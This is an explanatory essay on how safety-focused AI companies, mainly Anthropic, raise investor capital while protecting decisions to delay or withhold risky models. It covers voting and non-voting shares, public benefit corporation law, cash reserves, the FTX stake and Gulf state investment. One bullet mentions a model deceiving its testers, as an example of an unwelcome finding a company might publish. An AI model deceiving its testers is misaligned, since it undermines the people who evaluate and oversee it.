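# Raising outside capital without giving up control: the risks for AI companies founded on safety

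## What investors buy, and which decisions a safety-focused company wants to protect

A safety-focused AI company develops advanced AI while believing it could do catastrophic harm, and commits to accepting some commercial cost to reduce that danger. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is the best documented example. In October 2026 it told prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with a similar purpose.

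Building AI systems costs far more than founders and donors can supply, so the companies sell stakes to outsiders. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors on that scale mostly want a return, and some may use any power their stakes give them to press for faster or riskier sales. How much power they get depends on what the company sells them.

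### The decisions at stake

Safety and profit do not conflict in most of what an AI company does. Anthropic made this point when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company that now elects most of its directors. Commercial success pays for safety research, the company argued, and the trustees would have no reason to intervene in ordinary business. The trouble lies in a smaller set of choices, called mission decisions below, in which safety may cost money:

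- Delaying a release, restricting who may use a model, or withholding it. The company loses sales while competitors keep selling.
- Refusing a customer whose intended use looks dangerous. A less careful competitor may take the contract.
- Publishing unwelcome findings, for instance that the company's own model deceived its testers. Such a report can put off customers and attract regulators.
- Pausing development. Salaries and computing bills continue, and the next product arrives late.

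In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who advises international bodies on AI standards, describes the pressure inside a company that considers a delay. Sales staff have promised delivery, the company has reserved computing capacity, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, including its effect on cash, customer obligations and executives' pay. Competition adds to the pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), wonders whether American developers will loosen their safeguards as less restrictive Chinese models gain ground.

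Executives usually make these decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for judging whether a model is safe enough to develop or release, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on most risk assessments, as Sharma notes. The board and the LTBT must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create the risk. But directors appoint the chief executive, and in an ordinary company shareholders elect the directors. An investor who wants a different mission decision can therefore try to replace the people who make it.

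### Shares, directors and votes

A share is a claim on part of a company's value, usually with a vote attached. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the state's code gives each share one vote by default. Shareholders use these votes to elect directors and to approve fundamental changes such as mergers and amendments to the charter, the company's founding document. They do not vote on whether to release a model. The board oversees strategy and hires and fires top management.

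Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Anthropic concluded from this that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

Companies normally raise money by issuing new shares, which dilutes the existing owners. Suppose the two founders of an invented AI developer, Quayside, own all of its shares, 350,000 each. Quayside issues 300,000 new shares to an investor at $1,000 apiece. It receives $300 million, the company is now worth $1 billion, and the founders' combined stake has dropped from 100% to 70%. If Quayside later issues another 600,000 shares to new investors, the founders' stake will fall to 43.75%, and they will have lost their majority without selling any shares.

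Venture investors, who finance young private companies, seldom buy the same common shares as the founders. They prefer convertible preferred shares, which pay their holder before the founders if the company is sold or closes down. The holder can exchange them for common shares when that would pay more. Suppose a buyer acquires Quayside for $500 million after the first round. With common shares, the investor would receive 30%, or $150 million, whereas convertible preferred shares would return its full $300 million and leave the founders $200 million. Participating preferred shares, a variant that favors the investor more, would pay the $300 million plus 30% of the remainder, for a total of $360 million. If the price were $2 billion, an investor with plain convertible preferred shares would convert them and collect $600 million.

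Many preferred shares also carry anti-dilution protection against a later sale of stock at a lower price. Under the harshest form, the full ratchet, the investor's shares convert as if the investor had paid the new price. If Quayside had to sell its next shares at $500, the first investor's 300,000 shares would convert into 600,000. The founders could therefore lose part of their stake to the investor if a costly safety delay lowered the share price.

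A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated conditions, so its holder begins as a lender and may end up a large owner. If a $50 million note converts at $1,000 a share and the shares have since reached $4,000, the holder is due stock worth $200 million, and the company must record the larger obligation in its accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic could report a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, while taking in more cash than it spent, because a rise in its stock had increased the value of its notes.

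### Selling the profits and the votes separately

Delaware law lets a company separate the claim on profits from the vote. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Holders of non-voting shares keep only the votes the law guarantees, chiefly a class vote on charter amendments that would harm their shares' rights (Delaware Code, 2024). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes one class of shares that has economic value but no votes beyond those the law requires, and three others that carry votes on at least some matters but no economic rights.

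Venture investors were already separating these rights decades earlier. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Investors held roughly half of the claim on the companies' value, founders about 30%, and employees and others the rest. But investors had a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and directors whom both had agreed on had the deciding votes.

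The contracts also gave investors more control if the company did badly and less if it did well. In 18% of cases, poor performance would give investors control of the board. One contract gave them voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure, and another gave them three more board seats if net worth fell below a set level. In almost 15% of the rounds, investors held back part of the promised money until the company met some condition, which is known as milestone funding. About 95% of the rounds had a clause that converted the investors' shares to common stock, ending their special rights, once the company went public on good enough terms. The median share price required was three times what the investors had paid.

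These deals were small, with a median commitment of $4.5 million, and the researchers already knew the 14 firms, so the percentages are weak evidence about an AI company raising billions today. The design of the contracts is more useful, because most of the triggers were commercial. A clause that gives investors board seats when earnings miss a target works the same way whether managers ran the business badly or held back a dangerous model. Founders could escape these terms by listing the company at triple the price, which also rewards speed.

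### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The directors must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted that benefit and those people's interests.

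A company's legal form matters most when someone offers a great deal of money for it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said Musk's bid was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more room to refuse such a bid. In July 2026, in the first ruling on their duties, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a court could not judge a PBC's sale of control by the usual test of whether directors had sought the best price.

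That ruling, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, also shows the form's limits. A private PBC needed capital and turned to two existing investors, one of which already had two nominees on the board. The investors received convertible debt that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. It relied on a statutory safe harbor, under which PBC directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, welcome the flexibility this gives boards. Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advises Anthropic.

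The same flexibility protects a board that leans toward profit. Only stockholders can sue over how the board balances profit and the public interest, and under the Delaware Code they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The law-school text on Open Casebook describes the directors' duty as "a bit toothless". Anthropic judged PBC status insufficient because it lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them answerable only to stockholders. A PBC board is allowed to delay a risky model, but whether it does depends largely on who the directors are.

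### One sale, two outcomes

Quayside's first investor pays $300 million for 30% of the company's value. Suppose the investor has no contractual right to a board seat and every seat is up for election. The Delaware Code (2023) provides that, by default, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

| | Investor buys voting shares | Investor buys non-voting shares |
|---|---|---|
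| Investor's share of value | 30% | 30% |
| Investor's share of votes | 30% | 0% |
| The founders vote together | Founders elect the whole board | Founders elect the whole board |
| The founders back rival candidates | Investor decides which founder wins | Tie, and the sitting directors stay |
| Quayside issues 600,000 more shares of the same kind | Founders have 43.75% of votes, and investors acting together can elect the board | Founders have 43.75% of value and every vote |

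While the founders agree, the investor's voting shares win it no board seats, because its candidates lose by 700,000 votes to 300,000. If the two founders, with 350,000 votes each, disagree about whether to pause development, the investor's own candidates would still lose. But the investor could add its 300,000 votes to those of the founder who wants to continue, and that founder's candidates would win every seat. With non-voting shares, the investor would have no votes to add. The later share issue matters even more, because it can take control of the board from the founders even when they agree.

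The investor with non-voting shares still has ways to object when Quayside delays a release. It can decline to join the next funding round. New investors will notice, since an existing investor knows the business better than they do, and they may offer less or stay away. If its contract allows, it can sell its shares, which may lower the price Quayside gets for new ones. It can also sue. If Quayside is a PBC, a 30% stake easily clears the ownership threshold, and although the safe harbor makes the investor unlikely to win, a lawsuit takes up the company's time and money. If the investor is a strategic one, meaning it is also a supplier, customer or competitor of Quayside, it may be able to withdraw something the company needs, such as computing power.

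### Formal control and informal influence

Formal control is the legal power to elect directors, pass shareholder resolutions or veto company actions. It usually comes from votes, but a contract can also grant it. If Quayside had promised not to borrow money or sell the company without the investor's consent (a term called a protective provision), the investor would have some formal control without owning any voting shares.

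Informal influence is the ability to change a company's decisions without formal control. Investors can exert it by refusing new money, selling shares or withdrawing computing power. Threatening to sue is also informal influence, because a lawsuit doesn't let the plaintiff choose directors or pass a resolution. Informal influence can matter even where investors have no vote. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors.

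This kind of influence can also become control. The company in *Drakes Landing* needed cash, and the investors who provided it obtained the right to nearly 85% of the stock. Formal control is recorded in charters and contracts, many of which a listed company must file publicly, but an investor can say privately that it may not invest in the next round and leave no such record. Directors who expect an investor to withhold money may drop a costly safety measure before the investor says anything.

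## Deciding how much outside money to raise

An investor's threat to withhold money only works on a company that needs it. Founders' control therefore depends on how much the company raises and how quickly it spends it, as well as on the votes and contract terms that come with the money. Founders of a safety-focused AI company can raise as much as investors will give them and try to build the most capable models in the industry. They can raise less and grow more slowly. Or they can sell no shares and fund the company with donations, grants and customers' payments.

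### The case for scale

The best-known argument for raising a lot of money comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company argued that safety researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of that danger.

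Anthropic concluded that a safety organization has to develop its own AI systems because renting access to another company's model would not be enough. A paying customer can send a model questions and read its answers, but usually can't examine its internal workings or retrain it freely. Developing these systems is expensive, and Anthropic guessed that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years. An organization that had to stay near the frontier would therefore have to keep raising much larger sums.

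Anthropic's later statements put more weight on influence. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a hostile commenter on the forum Hacker News, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "cede that ground" to others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made a similar point on the day of the stock market listing, when he said it would make a "gigantic difference" whether people neglected safety or were "obsessed" with it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Neither statement explains how one company's success would make its competitors more careful. That could happen if customers came to expect the same safeguards from every supplier, or if lawmakers copied the company's rules.

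Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-minded research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As evidence of its restraint, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

### The case against

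Critics of this strategy reply that the money funds a race, because a company that raises billions to match its rivals gives them a reason to raise more. The company also takes on obligations as it reserves computing capacity, hires staff and leads its shareholders to expect growth. A pause that would once have cost a few months of salaries could now leave it unable to make payments it has already promised.

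Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's listing documents gives this view some support. He reads the core business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of intentions, since a company selling shares has reasons to sound ordinary.

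The research argument is partly right. Anthropic's own 2023 account describes useful work on small language models. Its researchers found a mechanism in them that seems to drive much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its instructions. They also planned to deliberately train harmful tendencies into small models, which would be too weak to do damage. Researchers can now also download some large models to study or retrain, without building their own, although this helps only if those models are close enough to the frontier. Some questions still require full access to a frontier model. But Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 shows that a company can train such a model and study it without selling it, at least for a while.

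The money also hasn't made Anthropic ready for its own technology. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic concedes that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. A supporter would reply that only a large company could do all that work, while a critic would say that Anthropic should have done it before building the models.

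The influence argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. If the company will slow down only when others do, its size reduces the danger mainly by helping it persuade or pressure them. The research argument can justify raising enough to train and study a frontier model. The case for raising more rests largely on the influence argument, which has little evidence to support it.

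### What founders pay for keeping control

Founders who refuse to share control may find it harder to raise money. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) measured this trade-off using surveys from 2005 to 2012 of 6,130 private American companies in technology and the life sciences. The median company had 26 employees and had raised $7 million.

He scored founder control from 0 to 2. A company earned one point if a founder was still chief executive, and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. He compared this score with the company's valuation just before the money from its latest funding round came in. About half of the companies answered the survey more than once, so he could compare each one with itself over time, which removed the effect of anything about a company that stayed the same. He also adjusted for each company's age, executives,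 investors and board size.

In Wasserman's data, each extra point of founder control went with a valuation 14.6% lower when he compared companies with themselves and 18.0% lower when he compared all the companies with one another. He reports these differences as 17.1% and 22.0%, which are slightly too high because they describe the rise in valuation when a founder gives up a point of control. The corrected figures come from his effects on the logarithm of valuation, −0.158 and −0.199, since e^−0.158 is about 0.854 and e^−0.199 about 0.820. By the same conversion, each point of control went with about 26% less capital raised in the within-company comparison.

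The pattern did not appear in companies up to two years old but was clear from the third year on. It was about equally strong in industries that need a lot of capital and in those that need little.

One of Wasserman's examples is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. To raise two large rounds, Cirne gave venture investors three of the five board seats. When the company prepared to raise more, the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor led Wily to a $375 million sale, which Cirne admits he could not have achieved himself. Cirne funded his next company with his own money for as long as he could and kept control of its board.

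The study does not prove that founder control lowers a company's value. Investors may pick the most promising companies and then insist on board seats, and Wasserman does not assume that causation runs in one direction. Only 10% to 20% of the companies he approached responded each year. His control score covers the chief executive's job and board seats but not share classes, the main device Anthropic uses. The study also measures value only in money. A founder who used control to stop a dangerous product might knowingly accept a lower valuation. Wasserman also notes that investors can push a young company to take bigger risks for growth, which raises the chance that it fails completely.

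Even if the 14.6% lower valuation is taken at face value, founders can bear it. Quayside, the invented developer whose founders sold 30% of their company for $300 million, was worth $700 million before the investment. At a valuation 14.6% lower, about $598 million, the same $300 million would have bought 33.4%, so the founders would have given up another 3.4 percentage points of the value to keep control. The 26% drop in capital raised is a greater risk for a company that needs frontier-scale computing, because accepting a lower price doesn't help if the capital is unavailable.

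### What Anthropic raised

Anthropic announced a first round of $124 million in May 2021. In March 2025 it raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round that September. *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*, published by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, lists a $30 billion round in February 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) lists a $65 billion round in May. The company listed at a $1.5 trillion valuation, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

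| Round | Raised | Valuation | Approximate share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 (listing and private sale) | $107 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7.1% |

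The table omits some earlier rounds and separate deals with large technology companies. The last column divides the money raised by the valuation.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised about 30 times as much as in March 2025, in exchange for only a slightly larger share of the company. Someone who owned 10% before March 2025 and neither bought nor sold shares would own about 7% after these five rounds, not counting stock issued to employees or in other deals. When a company's valuation rises this fast, it can raise enormous sums with modest dilution, so raising even more becomes very tempting.

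The dilution still adds up. The seven co-founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, a pledge that Inquisitr values at $112 billion at the listing price. Their whole stake was therefore worth about $140 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. With one vote per share, they would have held only a small minority of the votes.

Adding up announced rounds can count the same money twice. The May 2026 round apparently included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by Augment, a firm that deals in private shares. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) found that $12.5 billion of the November money came out of what Google and the chipmaker AMD had already agreed to provide. Mowshowitz puts the total raised before the listing at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still on hand. The listing and private sale then brought in nearly $120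 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

Anthropic had reached the frontier while using up only about $10 billion of its investors' money, the gap between $141 billion and $131 billion, because customers paid for much of the rest. In the first half of 2026 it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It needed the money from a record listing mainly for the far larger computing bills it had agreed to pay later, not to keep its existing research going.

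Strong demand for Anthropic's shares also weakened any single investor's influence. Some early backers reportedly skipped the May 2026 round to wait for the listing, according to BitMEX, but Anthropic still raised $65 billion at two and a half times its February valuation. In a weaker market, their absence could have hurt the company badly.

### Raising less, or raising money without a product

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A donation doesn't give the donor shares or the right to elect directors, but donors can stop giving, and a nonprofit can't spend pledged money until it arrives. In 2019, with computing costs rising, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while capping their returns.

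Other ways of avoiding investors also have drawbacks. Wasserman describes the founder of Steria, an information technology company, who refused outside capital and gave employees no stock. He remained chief executive, but the company grew much more slowly. Young technology companies can rarely borrow from a bank instead, because they own little they could offer as collateral.

A company that studies other developers' models can manage with far less money. Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models, and Conjecture, a London safety company, have raised money from private investors. Private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements, so outsiders can't easily judge how much control their investors have.

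Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised large sums without selling anything or earning revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has one goal and one planned product, and it does not compete over frequent releases. The company calls this approach "scale in peace", according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). In 2025 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation that 机器之心 puts at $32 billion, more than six times the 2024 figure.

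Investors will sometimes fund a company because it has a respected researcher and a distant goal. A company without customers loses no sales when it delays a model. The Israeli business newspaper Globes has reported that SSI turned down a takeover offer from Meta.

SSI still needed much more computing power. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the investment at $5 billion. Estimates of how much SSI has raised in total differ. 智东西 cites $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion as the overall total.

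Globes reported, without naming a source, that by August 2026 some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said publicly that the first model would arrive within days, while Sutskever stayed silent. No public launch appears to have followed by early December 2026. The evidence of pressure is weak, but Baker had set a public expectation about when SSI would release a model, which is a decision about its mission.

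### Cash and the power to refuse

Suppose Quayside has not yet sold any shares. Its founders own 700,000 shares, investors will pay $1,000 for each new share, and the company spends $10 million a month more than it earns. The founders must choose between raising $120 million and raising $300 million. They plan to release a new model after six months.

Just before the release, testers find that the model helps users plan attacks, and engineers need another six months to fix the problem. An investor offers new funding, but only if Quayside releases the model on schedule.

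| | Quayside raised $120 million | Quayside raised $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the company | 85.4% | 70% |
| Cash at the start | 12 months' worth | 30 months' worth |
| Cash when the investor makes the offer | $60 million, or 6 months' worth | $240 million, or 24 months' worth |
| Cash after the six-month delay | None | $180 million, or 18 months' worth |

After the smaller round, Quayside can refuse the offer only if it finds another investor quickly. Its money runs out the same month the safer model is ready, and every new investor will see that. After the larger round, it can refuse the offer, fix the model and still have a year and a half to look for better terms.

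The founders would have kept more of the company with the smaller round if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose Quayside later raised the remaining $180 million at $1,500 a share. The founders would end up with 74.5%, compared with 70% if they had raised everything at the start. But if they had to raise it during the delay and could get only $500 a share, they would be left with 59.3%. Raising the full amount early insures the founders against having to sell shares at a low price, and they give up less control if the new shares carry no votes.

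This insurance works only if Quayside leaves the money unspent. If the founders use the larger round to lease more computing capacity, and spending exceeds income by $25 million a month, their $300 million will last 12 months, the same as the smaller round would have. They will have sold 30% of the company and be no better able to refuse the investor. The lease may also be harder to cancel than a hiring plan. A board that wants the larger round for protection should set aside enough cash for a long delay before it signs new commitments.

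Anthropic has much more money than it needs to meet its short-term commitments. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The $131 billion it held before the listing would cover those almost twice, even if customers paid nothing, and the listing added about $117 billion. But those two sums together would cover only a little more than a quarter of its longer-term commitments, which come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The rest has to come from customers or further financing, and a long delay to an important model could reduce both sources.

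## Choosing which investors to accept

A company with spare cash can more easily refuse an investor's demands, but who holds its shares still matters. Selling shares without votes removes only part of the risk. A non-voting investor may have obtained its money by fraud or may own part of a competitor. It may also go bankrupt, and its shares may then pass to owners the company did not choose. If the company expects to need the investor's money again, it also has a reason to keep that investor happy.

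Founders need to know where the money comes from, what else the investor wants, who could later take over the stake, and whether they will need more money from the same investor. Anthropic has faced each of these issues, first with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later with state investment funds from the Persian Gulf.

### FTX's half-billion dollars

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021, at a valuation of $3.4 billion according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Several other members backed Anthropic in its first years.

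Dario Amodei explained the terms in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile that puts FTX's original stake at 13.56%. He said Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected rapid progress in AI and cared about safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. He said Bankman-Fried's conduct "turned out to be much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined. Amodei gave this account after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, when he had reason to want to look careful. However, crypto.news' *Sovereign funds circle FTX’s $1b stake in Anthropic* also describes FTX's holding as Class B shares without voting rights, which supports that part of his account.

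FTX collapsed in November 2022 with a shortfall of roughly $8 billion. Pasricha and Ryan (2023) report in *FTX* that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had spent that money on investments, political donations and real estate. Anthropic may therefore have paid for some of its early research with money that belonged to FTX's customers.

Outsiders could not tell what would happen to FTX's stake in Anthropic. In an online discussion titled *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, one contributor pointed out that the answer depended on governing documents Anthropic had not published, and doubted that the shares would sell for anything close to what FTX had paid.

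The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to sell the exchange's assets to repay its customers and other creditors. By early 2024 the stake was 7.84% of Anthropic, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. Anthropic had issued many new shares since FTX invested, which probably explains most of the fall in FTX's percentage. A US judge approved the sale that February, and the estate sold the whole stake in two lots at about $30 a share.

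The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* list the main buyers in FTX's first sale of Anthropic shares, and BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million* lists two more. Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale* and BeInCrypto describe the second sale.

| | First sale, March 2024 | Second sale, filed May 31, 2024 |
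|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 29.5 million | 15 million |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million |
| Number of buyers | 24 | More than 20 |
| Largest buyer | ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi: 16.6 million shares for $500 million | G Squared, a venture capital fund: 4.5 million shares for $135 million |
| Other buyers | Jane Street ($100 million), Fidelity funds ($44 million), HOF Capital, the Ford Foundation | Gemini Ventures and other investment funds |

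The estate collected about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had invested. Anthropic's valuation has risen about eightyfold since then, so a patient owner would have made far more. But the estate's managers were working for people who wanted their money back and had no reason to care which buyers would suit an AI safety company.

Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors as buyers of FTX's stake in the company, and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. CNBC relied on anonymous sources. If they were right, Anthropic had some say over who could buy shares it had already sold, perhaps through a right to approve transfers, which private companies often write into their shareholder agreements.

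It did not exclude the rest of the Gulf. ATIC, which is connected to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by Abu Dhabi, bought 16.6 million shares, nearly 3% of Anthropic. A Gulf government now owned part of Anthropic, although Anthropic had still not raised money from one because the payment for the shares went to FTX's creditors.

### What the missing votes prevented

If FTX's shares had carried ordinary votes, Bankman-Fried would have held about 13.56% of the votes. That would not have given him control, but it might have decided a dispute among the founders. After FTX collapsed, the estate's managers would have cast those votes, with good reason to support any plan that produced cash quickly, such as selling the whole company.

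Keeping Bankman-Fried off the board probably mattered more. In 2022 Anthropic was holding back the first version of Claude, and as a director he would have helped oversee that decision. Anthropic would then have had to remove him while he faced criminal charges, in the same weeks that OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race to sell chatbots began.

The share terms did not determine who would own the shares next. For more than a year, one of Anthropic's larger shareholders was a bankrupt company under court supervision, and then dozens of new investors took its place. The terms also could not keep Anthropic from being associated with FTX. The 2025 profile of Amodei still mentions the investment, three years after the fraud came to light.

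A company that takes stolen money may also have to give it back. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX's estate sued the original owners of the exchange's European unit for at least $323.5 million, then agreed in February 2024 to drop the case. Anthropic's shares had gained so much value that the estate was better off selling them than disputing the purchase. The estate would have had more reason to sue a startup whose shares had become worthless, but that startup would also have been less able to pay.

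Shares can also gain votes when they change hands. Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, most non-voting shares belong to business partners, and they generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If FTX had owned such shares, the buyers would have received votes when its estate sold them. The rule makes sense when a partner sells to thousands of small investors on the stock market, since none of them gains much power, but it offers less protection when one large buyer takes the whole block. For now, the co-founders could use their special share to outvote such a buyer on most matters.

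### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

On July 20, 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and reported it within days. Amodei estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*).

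Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and giving its governments power over the technology. Anthropic would look for narrow, purely financial deals that limited investors' leverage, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, a short news digest. The American Bazaar reports that it would not build data centers in the region and would apply its usage policies there. A government with a data center on its territory could seize the chips or cut off the power, and might be able to steal the models that run there, none of which it could do by owning a small block of shares.

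He admitted that the separation would not be complete. If Anthropic hoped the same funds would invest again in later rounds, the funds would gain "some soft power" over it, as quoted in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Even if the funds made no threats, managers hoping for more money might avoid offending them.

An investor's soft power depends on how hard the investor would be to replace. Suppose Quayside, the invented AI developer, needs $500 million next year and hopes to get $200 million from a state fund that already owns non-voting shares. If other investors would put in up to $450 million, losing the fund would leave Quayside $50 million short, and it could delay some hiring. If the others would stop at $300 million, the gap would be $200 million, and Quayside would be reluctant to refuse the fund's requests. The fund's existing stake is the same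 in both cases. Founders can make this calculation before they accept an investor's first check, although they will have to guess the numbers.

Amodei also conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators", and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for a business to follow. He blamed competition in the industry for the choice. In the passage quoted by The American Bazaar, he said that Anthropic had failed to stop the flow of Gulf money "at the collective level" and was now "stuck with it as an individual company".

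The argument from competition has some force. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, was already backing OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, so a refusal by Anthropic would not have kept the UAE out of frontier AI and might only have left Anthropic with less money than its rivals. But the same reasoning would excuse almost anything a competitor had already done. A company that exists to behave better than its rivals needs some limit that it keeps even when they ignore it, and the clearest one Amodei offered was the ban on data centers in the Gulf.

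### The objections

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as an abandonment of principle, noting that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds only a year earlier. In June 2026, The Intercept made the more specific criticism that Anthropic had just published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, even though an absolute monarchy owned part of the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE uses AI surveillance extensively, much as China does. He took the investment as a sign that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarian governments were more cynical than sincere.

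Amodei had expected this criticism, which he called a "Comms Headache" in the memo and attributed to commentators who misunderstood the substance. A company can take a government's money and still want to deny it chips without contradicting itself. But if lawmakers and competitors stop believing that Anthropic means what it says, it loses some of the influence it hopes to have over them. The damage to its reputation is therefore one of the deal's downsides.

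MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, poses a more practical problem. He is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX. The Intercept cites news reports and a 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that link Sheikh Tahnoun to the hacking and surveillance of dissidents. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

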